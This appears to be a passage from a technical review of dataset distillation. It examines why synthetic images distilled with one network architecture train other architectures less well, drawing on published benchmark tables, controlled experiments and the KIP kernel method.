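DataDAM is a 2023 method that matches attention maps, which record where in an image each layer responds most strongly. Accuracy drops by 33 points from ConvNet to ResNet18 with the original gradient matching, but by less than one point with Deng and colleagues' method. Their method's accuracy varies slightly more across architectures at 10 images per class, with 59.9% on the ConvNet and between 56.8% and 58.0% on the other three architectures.

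The ResNet18 result is weaker evidence of transfer because the method itself uses a ResNet18. The term that pulls same-class images together uses features from a ResNet18 trained on the real data for 30 epochs. Deng and colleagues say that using a second network helps the images generalize. AlexNet and VGG11 were not used in distillation, so the drop of 1.7 points on each is a better measure of transfer. IDM also packs several reduced images into each stored image and enlarges them for training, so 50 stored images per class provide more than 50 training examples.

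Networks with similar raw scores can also lose different shares of their full-data accuracy. Deng and colleagues don't report full-data accuracy for each network, but if Zhao and colleagues' figures are roughly right for Deng and colleagues' setup, the ConvNet keeps about 80% of its full-data accuracy and the ResNet18 about 74%. That 6-point gap is an improvement on the 20-point gap for trajectory matching at the same size.

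*Hyperbolic Dataset Distillation* (Li, Li et al., 2025) reports a fairly small accuracy gap without using a second architecture in synthesis. Its method also adapts distribution matching. It places the features in hyperbolic space, a curved geometry in which the average gives more weight to typical examples of a class than to unusual ones, and then brings the real and synthetic averages together. When added to IDM, the method reached 61.3% accuracy on the ConvNet and 56.8% to 58.6% on AlexNet, VGG11 and ResNet18, using 10 images per class on CIFAR-10.

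The improvement depends on the method to which hyperbolic geometry is added. For IDM, the largest drop in the comparison shrinks from 8.4 points to 4.5. For ordinary distribution matching, hyperbolic geometry raises the scores, but the largest drop is still 10.1 points. Hyperbolic geometry may therefore improve the images in general without reducing their dependence on the ConvNet by much.

### ImageNet and vision transformers

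Matching methods also show the gap on larger datasets. Zhao and colleagues tested TESLA, a memory-saving form of trajectory matching, on ImageNet-1K at 64 by 64 pixels with 10 images per class. The ConvNet reached 17.8%, or 46% of its full-data accuracy. A VGG11-BN reached 17.6%, but this was only 32% of its full-data accuracy, and a ResNet18-BN reached 13.7%, or 28%. TESLA gives its images soft labels, so soft labels alone don't remove the gap.

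Most methods for full-resolution ImageNet work differently. SRe2L, from 2023, first trains a ResNet18 on the real data. The network's batch-normalization layers store a running mean and variance for each channel, which together summarize the real images. SRe2L then optimizes synthetic images, starting from noise, until they produce similar statistics in every layer and the network assigns them the intended class. The same network then generates soft labels for many augmented versions of each synthetic image. This avoids the compute-intensive matching of two training runs, and the ResNet18 serves as both the distillation network and the teacher.

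*Large Scale Dataset Distillation with Domain Shift* (Loo, Maalouf and colleagues, 2024) compares its own method, D3S, with SRe2L and CDA, a successor to SRe2L. D3S also matches correlations between channels and uses five trained ResNet18s instead of one. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet-1K at 50 images per class.

| Evaluation network | SRe2L | CDA | D3S |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 (distillation network) | 46.8 | 53.5 | 60.2 |
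| ResNet50 | 55.6 | 61.3 | 65.8 |
| ResNet101 | 60.8 | 61.6 | 65.3 |
| DenseNet-121 | 49.7 | 57.4 | 63.6 |
| RegNet-Y-8GF | 60.3 | 63.2 | 67.2 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 53.5 | 62.6 | 67.3 |
| DeiT-Tiny | 15.4 | 32.0 | 36.9 |

The convolutional networks all do better than the ResNet18 that produced the images, the opposite of what happens with the ConvNet on CIFAR-10. DeiT-Tiny, a small vision transformer, does much worse. Its scores are a good deal higher with D3S than with SRe2L but remain more than 20 points below the ResNet18's. Loo and colleagues give full-data accuracy only for the ResNet18 (69.8%), so the table can't show how much of DeiT-Tiny's shortfall comes from poor transfer from the ResNet18 and how much from transformers needing more data or longer training than convolutional networks.

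Loo and colleagues suggest that D3S transfers well because it rests on a bound that doesn't mention the architecture. For any classifier whose loss on a single example never exceeds $C$,

$$\ell_{\text{real}} \;\le\; \ell_{\text{syn}} + \frac{C}{2\sqrt{2}}\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\text{real}}\,\|\,p_{\text{syn}}\big)},$$

where $\ell_{\text{real}}$ and $\ell_{\text{syn}}$ are the classifier's average losses on real and synthetic data, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the distribution of synthetic images and labels is from the real one. If the two distributions are close, any network that fits the synthetic data should also do well on real data.

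This explanation isn't very convincing. The exact divergence between a continuous distribution of real images and a finite set of synthetic ones is infinite, so D3S has to approximate it. It treats the features inside the trained ResNet18s as normally distributed and compares those, which makes the comparison depend on the architecture. Loo and colleagues acknowledge that the method no longer optimizes the bound itself. SRe2L and CDA, which don't start from the bound, show the same pattern across networks. All three methods rely on the teacher's soft labels, which are a simpler explanation for the pattern.

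### Disagreements between published tables

Published scores for the same method often differ, for reasons ranging from copying errors to different networks. For augmented gradient matching on a ResNet18, with 10 images per class on CIFAR-10, the hyperbolic paper by Li and colleagues reports 35.9%, Zhao and colleagues report 42.0%, and *Generative Dataset Distillation* reports 42.8%. The lowest figure is probably a copying error, because the same table also lists 35.9 ± 1.3 for AlexNet, two columns away, and *Generative Dataset Distillation* gives that score only for AlexNet. The other two scores agree within their standard deviations. Switching the ResNet18 from instance to batch normalization makes a bigger difference, lowering Zhao and colleagues' score from 42.0% to 38.0%.

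The accuracy a method loses on VGG11 can depend heavily on the normalization layer, which papers do not always name. For Zhou and colleagues' method, *Generative Dataset Distillation* lists 59.4% on VGG11, 6 points below the ConvNet, without naming the layer. Zhao and colleagues list 56.8% for the same method on VGG11-BN, a loss of 9 points, and 35.0% on VGG11-IN, a loss of 31.

The baseline scores are also inconsistent. For the same dataset and size, both Deng and colleagues and the hyperbolic paper list IDM's ConvNet accuracy as 57.3% in their main comparison and 53.0% in their cross-architecture table. Deng and colleagues reran IDM to get the first figure, so the second probably comes from an earlier publication. Their method beats the first figure by 2.6 points and the second by 6.9. If IDM's scores on the other networks are also out of date, the two papers may overstate how much they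 reduce IDM's cross-architecture gap.

Scores can also vary within one paper. Zhao and colleagues report both 41.2% and 39.7% for a ResNet18-IN trained on 50 trajectory-matching images per class for CIFAR-100. Differences of a point or two between networks or methods are therefore too small to interpret, even when they exceed the printed standard deviations.

### Training settings

There is no single correct way to train on a distilled dataset, and the usual settings have changed over time. *DD-Ranking* lists the evaluation settings of 13 methods. The six designed mainly for small images train for 1,000 epochs with plain gradient descent and batches of 256. The seven designed for larger datasets train for 300 epochs with AdamW, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight, and batches of 100 to 1,024. They also use stronger augmentation, including CutMix, which pastes a piece of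 one image into another.

These choices can affect accuracy more than the images do. On ImageNet-1K at 10 images per class, turning off augmentation lowered accuracy from 48.6% to 12.5% for the EDC method and from 42.0% to 15.3% for RDED, which reversed their ranking. Loo and colleagues raised a ResNet18's accuracy from 39.1% to 50.1% by training it on the same D3S images for 900 epochs instead of 300. At 50 images per class, the gain was only 2.5 points.

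An 11-point increase from longer training is as large as many reported cross-architecture gaps. If a bigger network learns more slowly from a small dataset, training every network for the number of epochs that suits the ConvNet overstates the gap. Tuning the settings for each network separately avoids this, but it requires real validation images and more computation, which partly defeats the purpose of a tiny training set.

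### What soft labels hide

Soft labels can hold more information than the images they describe. Loo and colleagues' main tests used a new set of labels for each of 300 epochs, so every ImageNet-1K image had 300,000 stored probabilities, about twice the number of values in the image. Networks that train on such a dataset learn largely by imitating the teacher.

*Rethinking Dataset Distillation* (Dey, Sahdev and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of the accuracy depends on these labels by training a ResNet18 on ImageNet-1K at 50 images per class in three ways: with hard labels, with one fixed soft label per image, and with many soft labels per image, one for each augmented version. RDED, which appears in the table, crops patches from real photographs, keeps those that a trained network classifies confidently, and joins them into new images without optimizing pixels.

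| Training images | Hard labels | One soft label each | Many soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRe2L | 9.8 | 27.6 | 52.6 |
| RDED | 38.5 | 38.8 | 54.4 |
| Random real images | 28.5 | 48.5 | 58.1 |
| Full dataset | 62.5 | 62.5 | 62.5 |

With hard labels, RDED is almost 29 points ahead of SRe2L. With many soft labels, the difference is less than two points, and random photographs beat both. In further tests with subsets of real images, once there were more than about 10 images per class, accuracy under many soft labels depended mostly on the amount of training and hardly at all on which images were used.

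In Loo and colleagues' table, a ResNet101 trained on SRe2L's images reached 60.8% on ImageNet, but with many soft labels. With hard labels, SRe2L's images give even a ResNet18, the network the method distills with, only about a third of the accuracy that random photographs do. A high score on a new architecture with many soft labels is therefore weak evidence that the images transfer, because the labels alone may be transferring.

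*A Label is Worth a Thousand Images in Dataset Distillation* (2024) provides direct evidence that labels can transfer without image optimization. It pairs real images with a teacher's soft labels and reports that the student still performs well when the teacher has a different architecture. Adding teachers may help further. *Rethinking Dataset Distillation for Classification* cites earlier findings that mixing hard labels with soft labels from several teachers makes results more robust across architectures.

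Soft labels can also create a gap. *CaO$_2$* (2025) reports that a ResNet50 reached 1.0% accuracy, no better than guessing, when trained on diffusion-generated images of 100 ImageNet classes with soft labels from a ResNet18. The paper attributes this to the teacher, though one failure could have other causes, such as an unsuitable learning rate. Its other comparisons are less extreme. On ImageNette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes, hard labels were better at one image per class (31.8% vs. 22.6%) and soft labels were better at 50 (83.9% vs. 74.2%).

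### Reruns under one protocol

Two recent benchmarks rerun many methods and control for the labels. *DD-Ranking* takes the accuracy from each method's distilled images and subtracts the accuracy from random real images under the same settings. On CIFAR-10 at 10 images per class, trajectory matching beats random images by 30.9 points, the original gradient matching by 18.5 and distribution matching by 16.1. RDED beats them by 1.1 points, and SRe2L is 5.7 points worse. On CIFAR-100, SRe2L is 14.8 points worse. The older matching methods therefore produce images that are much more useful than random real ones, at least for small images and small networks.

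These main results don't measure the gap, because each method keeps the architecture from its own paper. A separate check of the benchmark's metrics adds AlexNet, VGG11, ResNet50 and two vision transformers. Dey and colleagues reran nine methods with hard labels but also divided them by scale, using a ResNet18 for five and a four-block ConvNet for four. On the ConvNet, trajectory matching beat both random images and the best coresets on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes of 64-by-64-pixel images.

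Running trajectory matching on the larger network from the start may not avoid the gap, because its loss gave little indication of which training images were better when Dey and colleagues tested it on a ResNet18. They computed the loss for many subsets of real images that differed in size and quality, and compared it with the accuracy of a network trained on each subset. The loss stayed nearly constant while the accuracy varied.

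The cross-architecture tables for CIFAR-10 also lack a row for random real images on each network. Deng and colleagues note that small datasets are typically difficult for a complex network like ResNet18, which would be true of 100 photographs as well as 100 distilled images. Dividing by full-data accuracy doesn't correct for this, since it compares the networks only when data are plentiful. Suppose a ResNet18 scored 15 points below a ConvNet on 100 random photographs. Most of its 19-point deficit on trajectory-matching images would then be due to the size of the dataset, and only about 4 points to the images' fit to the ConvNet. Applying *DD-Ranking*'s subtraction to each architecture separately would distinguish these two effects.

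## Controlled tests of what causes the gap

Zhong and Liu (2023), in *Towards Mitigating Architecture Overfitting on Distilled Datasets*, also trained their networks on random CIFAR-10 photographs to see how much of the gap comes from the size of the dataset alone. With 100 photographs, a ResNet50 scored 4.9 points below a three-layer ConvNet. With 100 images distilled using a ConvNet, the ResNet50 scored 18.6 points below the ConvNet when the images came from Zhou and colleagues' feature-regression method, and 35.5 points below when they came from trajectory matching. Most of the gap, measured in points, therefore comes from the distilled images rather than the size of the dataset.

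The gap on photographs looks small partly because both networks score low there. In the standard test, a ConvNet trained on 100 random photographs reaches 26% accuracy, compared with about 63% when trained on either distilled set. Guessing would give 10%. If Zhong and Liu's ConvNet also scored about 26%, the ResNet50 lost roughly 30% of the ConvNet's above-chance accuracy on photographs, 35% on Zhou and colleagues' images and 66% on the trajectory-matching images. By this rough measure, only the trajectory-matching images have a much larger gap than photographs.

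Training settings account for some of the trajectory-matching gap. When Zhong and Liu changed the optimizer, learning-rate schedule and augmentation, the ResNet50 rose from 28.1% to 39.8% on the same images and the ConvNet rose from 63.6% to 65.0%, which narrowed the gap from 35.5 points to 25.2.

### Changing only the normalization layer

Zhao and colleagues (2023) ran a more controlled test by changing only the ConvNet's normalization layer. They distilled CIFAR-10 once with instance normalization (ConvNet-IN) and once with batch normalization (ConvNet-BN), then trained both networks on each distilled set.

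| Method | Images per class | Made with IN, tested on IN | Made with IN, tested on BN | Made with BN, tested on BN | Made with BN, tested on IN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory matching | 10 | 63.5 | 47.3 | 54.2 | 50.5 |
| Gradient matching with augmentation | 10 | 51.7 | 43.3 | 45.8 | 34.8 |
| Distribution matching | 10 | 49.5 | 46.2 | 49.7 | 42.1 |
| Trajectory matching | 50 | 71.6 | 62.7 | 69.5 | 62.4 |

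With 10 trajectory-matching images per class, switching the evaluation ConvNet from instance normalization (IN) to batch normalization (BN) lowers accuracy by 16 points. Switching to a ResNet18-IN, which has a completely different layout, lowers it by 19. Changing one layer type can therefore reduce accuracy almost as much as changing the architecture. When trained on all the real data, the ConvNet-BN is two points more accurate than the ConvNet-IN, so it isn't a weaker network in general.

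The reverse swap lowers accuracy by only 4 points, but the other rows don't show that images made with BN are less specialized. With gradient and distribution matching, images made with BN lose more accuracy in the swap than those made with IN. With 50 trajectory-matching images per class, the two drops are nearly equal.

The drop is larger when moving to BN than to IN because the swap combines two effects. In the first row, mismatched normalization lowers accuracy by about 10 points, averaged over both directions. The ConvNet-IN is also about 6 points more accurate than the ConvNet-BN, averaged across the two trajectory-matching sets. Moving to BN therefore lowers accuracy by about 16 points (10 + 6), while moving to IN lowers it by about 4 (10 − 6). Trajectory matching also works 9 points worse with BN when the networks match, perhaps because its settings were tuned for IN. In every row,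 a mismatch lowers accuracy by 5 to 10 points on average.

Matching the normalization helps much less when the rest of the architecture differs. A ResNet18-IN beats a ResNet18-BN by only 2.4 points on the trajectory-matching images made with IN, and the ResNet18-BN leads by 1.2 points on those made with BN. Normalization is clearly one source of the gap, but matching it doesn't close the gap between a ResNet18 and a ConvNet.

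### Width and depth

Zhao and colleagues also tested trajectory-matching images on two variants of the ConvNet-IN used to create them, one with 256 filters per layer instead of 128 and the other with a fourth block. All networks in this table use instance normalization, and the distilled sets have 10 images per class.

| Evaluation network | CIFAR-10, distilled | CIFAR-10, full | CIFAR-100, distilled | CIFAR-100, full |
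|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNet | 63.5 | 86.6 | 38.2 | 57.8 |
| Twice the width | 64.8 | 88.3 | 39.9 | 62.0 |
| One extra block | 59.0 | 87.2 | 34.1 | 59.2 |
| ResNet18 | 44.7 | 92.4 | 26.3 | 66.5 |

Doubling the width slightly raises accuracy, while adding a block lowers it by about 4 points on both datasets. This would be surprising if the number of weights mattered most, because for CIFAR-10 the wider network has nearly four times as many weights as the original, and the deeper one has only about 1.4 times as many.

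Trajectory matching aims for specific weights in the original ConvNet, but the wide network trains on the images just as well, so the images cannot depend entirely on those weights. They seem to suit the ConvNet's general layout more than its exact weights. The depth result is harder to interpret because each block also halves the resolution, so the last layer of the deeper network receives a 2-by-2 grid of features instead of a 4-by-4 grid.

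### Four explanations and what they predict

Researchers have proposed several mechanisms for the gap. They overlap, but they make different predictions.

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Excess capacity: large networks overfit any tiny dataset | The gap is similar on equally small sets of photographs and grows with network size |
| High-frequency patterns: the images contain fine pixel textures that suit one architecture | Methods that produce more fine texture have larger gaps |
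| Architecture-specific features: only the distillation architecture can extract much of the class information | Other architectures, even after training on real data, misread the distilled images |
| Fit to training dynamics: the images produce useful weight updates in one kind of network | Other networks can recognize the images but learn poorly from them, and small changes to the training data hurt even the original architecture |

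### Excess capacity

Zhong and Liu argue that small and large networks can both fit a tiny training set perfectly, but the large ones generalize worse. This happens with photographs too. Their ResNets beat the ConvNet when trained on plenty of photographs but did worse with fewer than about 1,000. But the 4.9-point deficit at 100 photographs is far too small to explain the 35.5-point deficit on images made by trajectory matching.

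The width test also counts against capacity as the cause, if capacity means the number of weights. Depth is a better candidate, since a ResNet18 trained on the same trajectory-matching images reached 48.9% and the much deeper ResNet50 only 28.1%. But depth also changes how a network trains, so this comparison fits the training-dynamics explanation just as well.

Zhong and Liu looked for signs of overfitting in the curvature of the loss, or how sharply the loss rises as the weights move away from their final values. Flatter solutions often generalize better. The researchers trained a ResNet18 in several ways on 100 of Zhou and colleagues' images and estimated the 20 largest eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. Their full set of remedies gave the flattest solution and the highest accuracy, 66.6%.

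Curvature doesn't explain all of the improvement. Randomly skipping layers during training raised accuracy from 61.0% to 63.9% and flattened the loss considerably. Imitating a small ConvNet teacher raised accuracy to 64.0% but hardly flattened the loss. The analysis also doesn't include a comparison of curvature on distilled images with curvature on photographs, so it shows how to improve a ResNet18 on this dataset more than why it did badly.

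### High-frequency patterns

Distilled images often contain colorful, fine-grained textures that look like noise. *Understanding Dataset Distillation via Spectral Filtering* (Bo, Liu and Wang, 2025) gives a mathematical account of why some methods produce more of these textures.

Let $X$ be the matrix of features that a distillation network computes from a dataset, with one row per image, and let $Y$ hold the labels. The matrix $X^{\top}X$ describes how features vary together. Each eigenvector is a combination of features, and its eigenvalue $\lambda$ measures how strongly that combination varies across the data. Bo and colleagues associate large eigenvalues with coarse content, such as overall color, and small ones with fine detail.

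Distribution matching compares $X^{\top}Y$, the summed features of each class, and weights all these combinations equally. For trajectory matching, they consider a network in which only the last layer trains. The layer's weights along each combination then change independently. If the weight along a combination with eigenvalue $\lambda$ starts at $w_0$, and $b$ is the matching component of $X^{\top}Y$, then $K$ gradient steps of size $\alpha$ on the full dataset change it to

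$$w_K = (1-\alpha\lambda)^K\, w_0 + \frac{1-(1-\alpha\lambda)^K}{\lambda}\, b.$$

The fraction in front of $b$ is about $\alpha K$ when $\lambda$ is very small and about $1/\lambda$ when $\lambda$ is large, provided the steps are small enough for training to converge. Trajectory matching therefore gives relatively more weight to fine detail. A linear version of Zhou and colleagues' method, which uses the weight $1/(\lambda+\beta)$ with $\beta$ constant, does the same.

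These "frequencies" describe correlations between features, not spatial frequencies in an image. Bo and colleagues tested whether the two are related by measuring the power spectra of images distilled from Tiny ImageNet. As predicted, images from distribution and gradient matching had more power at low spatial frequencies, while those from trajectory matching and the method of Zhou and colleagues had more at high ones.

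The size of the cross-architecture gap doesn't follow this division. Zhou and colleagues' high-frequency images lose about 13 points between a ConvNet-BN and a ResNet18-BN, similar to the 12 points that distribution matching loses between the IN versions. The original gradient matching is on the low-frequency side, yet its 33-point drop was the largest in Deng and colleagues' comparison. Fine texture may contribute to the gap for a particular method, but it can't be the main reason gaps differ between methods.

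High frequencies can also be useful. In Bo and colleagues' own experiments with a ResNet18, filters that emphasized fine detail gave much better accuracy than a low-frequency filter, although the most extreme setting did worse. On ImageNet-1K at 50 images per class, their method, which gradually moves from low to high frequencies, reached 57.3% on a ResNet18 and 63.5% on a ResNet101, compared with 53.5% and 61.6% for CDA. The improvement is smaller on the ResNet101, the new architecture, and both methods rely on soft labels, so the comparison is weak evidence on whether the image textures transfer.

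*DIVER* (2026) treats architecture-specific patterns as noise and tries to remove them from finished distilled images. It passes the images through a pre-trained autoencoder, which compresses and reconstructs them, and a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise in steps. Better transfer afterward wouldn't prove that those patterns had limited transfer, because the models also add what they have learned from other images. A more direct test would remove the high frequencies from one distilled set and retrain both the ConvNet and the new architecture on it.

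### Features that one architecture extracts

Different networks can use different parts of the same picture to identify its class. Zhao, Su and colleagues (2024) studied this in *MetaDD* with class activation maps, which highlight the regions that contribute most to a network's prediction. They scaled each map to the range 0 to 1 and kept the regions above 0.5. They call the regions shared by all the networks "meta features" and each network's remaining regions its "heterogeneous features".

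A ResNet18, a GoogLeNet and an AlexNet shared substantial regions on real photographs, but their regions hardly overlapped on distilled images. On the distilled images, the network used for distillation had larger regions of its own than the other two. Zhao, Su and colleagues conclude that distilled images contain mostly features that only the distillation architecture can use.

To check that these regions matter, they erased pixels from Tiny ImageNet using the maps of six architectures and trained a vision transformer from scratch on what remained. Among the architecture-specific tests, erasing the transformer's own regions reduced its accuracy the most. Erasing the shared regions also caused a large drop. This is good evidence that architectures rely on different regions, but the test used real images and only one evaluation architecture, so it doesn't show that these differences cause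 the gap on distilled images.

The *MetaDD* method tries to increase the overlap. It adds four frozen networks, already trained on the real data, to an existing distillation method and minimizes

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{arch}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{var}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{pos}}.$$

The first term is the original distillation loss. The second is lower when the added networks classify each image correctly and agree with the distillation network's predictions. Its gradients also determine the activation maps. The third is the variance between the networks' maps at each position, so lowering it makes the networks use the same regions. The last is intended to strengthen positive activations, although the formula as printed would weaken them.

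With TESLA on ImageNet-1K at 10 images per class, the method raised average accuracy over eight networks from 10.6% to 13.1%, compared with 12.1% for a generator-based method. For the four networks not used in distillation, the average rose from 10.5% to 12.8%, so the benefit isn't confined to the added networks. On CIFAR-10 with trajectory matching, the unseen networks improved from 50.9% to 52.2%.

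These gains are fairly small. When Zhao, Su and colleagues tested the terms separately on CIFAR-10, the variance term improved trajectory matching from 52.1% to 52.9%, less than the spread between runs. They also don't report results for the ConvNet that made the images, so it isn't clear whether the gap shrank or the images improved for every network. If the gap arose mainly because networks use different image regions, aligning those regions should have helped more, unless the maps are a poor measure of what the networks use.

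An experiment by Zhao and colleagues (2023) more strongly supports the architecture-specific explanation. They helped a ResNet18 learn from distilled CIFAR-100 images by also training it to reproduce the features that another network, already trained on all the real data, computed from those images. The distilled images, 10 per class, were made using a wide ConvNet.

| Evaluation network | No extra features | ResNet18's features | ConvNet's features |
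|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNet | 43.7 | 34.1 | 48.6 |
| ResNet18 | 28.0 | 32.6 | 40.3 |

The ResNet18 scored almost 8 points higher when it learned from the ConvNet's features than when it learned from another ResNet18's. The ResNet18 features even made the ConvNet perform worse. The ResNet18's capacity and the images were the same in every case, so neither can explain the difference. A fully trained ConvNet seems to extract more useful information from these images than a fully trained ResNet18 does. Another possible explanation is that the ConvNet's features are easier to reproduce, and running the same test on real images would help rule this out.

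Other architectures can recognize many distilled images, so misreading alone doesn't explain the gap. *What is Dataset Distillation Learning?* trained four architectures on real photographs, then tested them on distilled CIFAR-10 images. All four recognized images from trajectory matching and an unrolling method with high accuracy. They did less well on images from distribution and gradient matching, but so did a ConvNet, which recognized only 70–80% of those. Most trajectory-matching images evidently contain class information that other architectures can read, but the finer features may be more useful for training some architectures than others.

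Distilled images carry traces of the networks that made them. *Turning Black Box into White Box* (2026) describes an attack that infers the distillation method and architecture from a distilled dataset. It relies on datasets being more alike when they were made with the same method and architecture. *Dataset Distillation via Drifting* (2026) used one method with seven pre-trained networks and reports visible differences between the resulting images. The paper also compared each distilled set with real images, using the other networks' features. Images made with CLIP, a model trained on pictures and their captions, covered the least of the real distribution, and images made with DINOv3 covered the most. The seven networks also differed in their training data and objectives, so architecture may not be the cause of these differences, and a recognizable trace doesn't necessarily reduce accuracy.

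### Fit to one network's training

Zhao and colleagues attribute the gap to a different kind of overfitting, in which the matching objectives fit the images to the distillation network's training process. This would explain why another architecture can recognize a distilled image but learn little from it. Unlike recognition, which depends only on the network's output for the image, learning depends on how the image changes thousands or millions of weights.

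Training on distilled images is fragile even with the original ConvNet. *What is Dataset Distillation Learning?* added between 2 and 50 real photographs per class to 10 distilled images and found that accuracy could fall. Some distilled pixels also have values outside the range of any real image, and clipping them to the normal range reduced accuracy from 58% to 44% for the unrolling method. The clipping result also suggests that unnatural pixel patterns play a role, but the test used only ConvNets, so it doesn't show that those patterns are specific to ConvNets.

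The same paper tested which part of training the distilled images reproduce. It compared a ConvNet trained on distilled data with ConvNets of similar accuracy that had either trained on random subsets of real data or trained on the full dataset and stopped early (after 90 of 300 iterations for trajectory matching). For all four distillation methods tested, the predictions of the network trained on distilled data matched those of the early-stopped networks more often than those of the subset-trained networks. In a full training run on real data, accuracy on the distilled images stopped improving by iteration 150, while accuracy on real test images kept rising.

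Distilled data therefore seem to capture mainly what a ConvNet learns early in training. If a deep ResNet learns useful features in a different order, images that speed up a ConvNet's early training may help the ResNet less. This explanation is plausible and fits the poor results for deeper networks, but the paper didn't compare the order of learning across architectures.

Luo and Xu (2025), in *Utility Boundary of Dataset Distillation*, express the problem mathematically. They use "configuration" to mean a choice of architecture, optimizer, augmentation and other training settings. For a configuration $a$, they measure how well the synthetic data $\mathcal{S}$ match the real data $\mathcal{T}$ by

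$$\Delta_a(\mathcal{T},\mathcal{S}) = \sup_{\theta}\,\big\lVert P_a(\theta)\big(\bar g_a(\theta;\mathcal{T}) - \bar g_a(\theta;\mathcal{S})\big)\big\rVert.$$

Here $\bar g_a$ is the average gradient on a dataset, and $P_a$ is any rescaling the optimizer applies. The supremum is the largest difference between the two datasets' updates at any weights. Distillation can make this difference small for one configuration and leave it large for another. Under the paper's assumptions, a small difference bounds the loss in accuracy, because training errors shrink at each step instead of accumulating.

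Luo and Xu's "coverage law" describes how the error depends on the number of synthetic images when one distilled dataset must work for many configurations. Part of the error can't be removed by adding images. The rest scales as $\sqrt{H/k}$, where $k$ is the number of synthetic images and $H$ is the logarithm of the number of substantially different configurations. Keeping this second part constant requires $k$ to grow in proportion to $H$. For example, going from 2 distinct configurations to 16 would take four times as many images. Luo and Xu prove upper and lower bounds with this scaling and report experiments that agree with it.

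The theory is easier to apply to different optimizers than to different architectures. Luo and Xu measure the distance between two configurations by comparing their updates at the same weights. Two optimizers can update the same ConvNet, but a ConvNet and a ResNet18 don't have the same weights, so it isn't clear how to compute the distance between them. The theory's assumption that training errors shrink is also doubtful for deep networks, since trajectory matching was developed because small mismatches accumulated in practice.

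Distilled images should still transfer to some extent if they capture the structure of the task. Kinoshita and colleagues suggest treating a deeper network as a first layer that learns features, followed by a function that turns them into an answer. Images that reveal the few input directions relevant to the task could then retrain the first layer in many architectures. The researchers don't consider this a full treatment, because all the layers of a real deep network learn together.

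## Datasets distilled with infinite-width kernels

If the cross-architecture gap came mainly from optimizing images against particular random weights, removing those weights from the calculation should shrink the gap. An infinitely wide network allows this, because a formula gives its average prediction after training. *Dataset Meta-Learning from Kernel Ridge-Regression* (Nguyen, Chen and Lee, 2020) used this formula in a distillation method called Kernel Inducing Points (KIP). *Dataset Distillation with Infinitely Wide Convolutional Networks* (Nguyen, Novak and colleagues, 2021) extended KIP to a convolutional network close to the standard ConvNet.

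### Why infinite width turns training into regression

Let $f(x)$ be a network's output for an image $x$. Suppose the network trains in very small gradient steps on examples $x_j$ with targets $y_j$, and the loss is half the squared error. Its output for any image then changes at the rate

$$\frac{d f(x)}{dt} = -\sum_j \Theta(x,x_j)\,\big(f(x_j)-y_j\big), \qquad \Theta(x,x') = \nabla_\theta f(x)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x').$$

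The function $\Theta$ is the neural tangent kernel. It is large when two images have similar gradients, so that a training step on one also changes the output for the other. For a linear model, the gradient is the input and the kernel is $x \cdot x'$, which does not change during training.

In a finite nonlinear network, $\Theta$ depends on the weights, so it differs between random starts and changes during training. Both effects fade as the layers get wider, provided the random weights are scaled to suit the width. Each weight has to move less to fit the data, so $\Theta$ stays close to its starting value. That value is a sum over so many random weights that it comes out nearly the same for every draw. In the limit the equation has constant coefficients. Its solution after unlimited training, averaged over random starts, is

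$$\bar f(x) = K_{xX}\,K_{XX}^{-1}\,y,$$

where $K$ is the limiting kernel, $K_{XX}$ holds the similarity between every pair of training images, and $K_{xX}$ holds the similarity between the new image and each training image. This is kernel regression, which predicts with a weighted sum of similarities. Individual infinitely wide networks still scatter around the average, because their outputs differ before training.

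### The KIP loss

KIP uses the synthetic images as the training data in this formula and measures the error on real images:

$$a = (K_{ss} + \lambda I)^{-1}\, y_s, \qquad L = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big\lVert K_{ts}\, a - y_t \big\rVert^2.$$

Here $X_s$ and $y_s$ are the synthetic images and labels, and $X_t$ and $y_t$ are a batch of real ones. The matrix $K_{ss}$ holds the similarities between synthetic images, and $K_{ts}$ those between real and synthetic ones. The first equation replaces the inner training loop. It finds the weight $a$ to put on each synthetic image so that the predictions fit the synthetic labels. Multiplying by $K_{ts}$ turns those weights into predictions for the real batch, and the outer loss is the squared difference between these predictions and $y_t$. The constant $\lambda$ keeps the matrix inverse stable and is about a millionth of a synthetic image's average similarity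 to itself. The labels are regression targets, not probabilities, so with ten classes the correct class gets 0.9 and every other class gets −0.1.

Each step draws a batch of real data, computes the loss without unrolling a training run, and adjusts the synthetic pixels to lower that loss. The labels can stay fixed or change along with the pixels.

The loss doesn't include a learning rate, an optimizer or a particular draw of weights, so KIP doesn't need to average over random initializations. But the kernel is still computed layer by layer for one architecture, using its depth, filter size and pooling. It also depends on the distribution of the initial weights, whose variance appears in the formula.

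Nguyen, Novak and colleagues tested how much the architecture matters by using three convolutional kernels for both distillation and evaluation. Images distilled with one kernel gave considerably lower accuracy when evaluated with the others. When they picked one of the three kernels at random for each distillation step, the images did well under all three, and only images distilled with the test kernel alone did better. This test used no finite networks, so dependence on architecture can't come entirely from particular random weights.

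Exact kernels for convolutional networks take a lot of computation. Nguyen, Novak and colleagues estimate that each step with 100 synthetic images and a batch of 5,000 real ones takes 460 seconds on one graphics processor. Their longest runs had 50,000 steps, which would take almost nine months at that rate, so they spread the work over hundreds of processors.

### From the kernel to a finite network

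KIP images are useful for ordinary deep learning only if finite networks can also learn from them. The table shows CIFAR-10 results from Nguyen, Novak and colleagues, who used the same convolutional architecture both as an infinite-width kernel and as a finite network.

| Images per class | Labels | Kernel | Finite network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fixed | 58.5 | 49.9 |
| 1 | Learned | 64.7 | 47.9 |
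| 10 | Fixed | 67.6 | 62.7 |
| 10 | Learned | 75.6 | 58.9 |
| 50 | Fixed | 72.5 | 68.6 |
| 50 | Learned | 78.4 | 66.1 |

At 10 images per class with fixed labels, moving to the finite network lowered accuracy by about 5 points. The drop was larger on harder tasks such as CIFAR-100, where accuracy fell from 45.2% to 28.3% with the same number of images per class.

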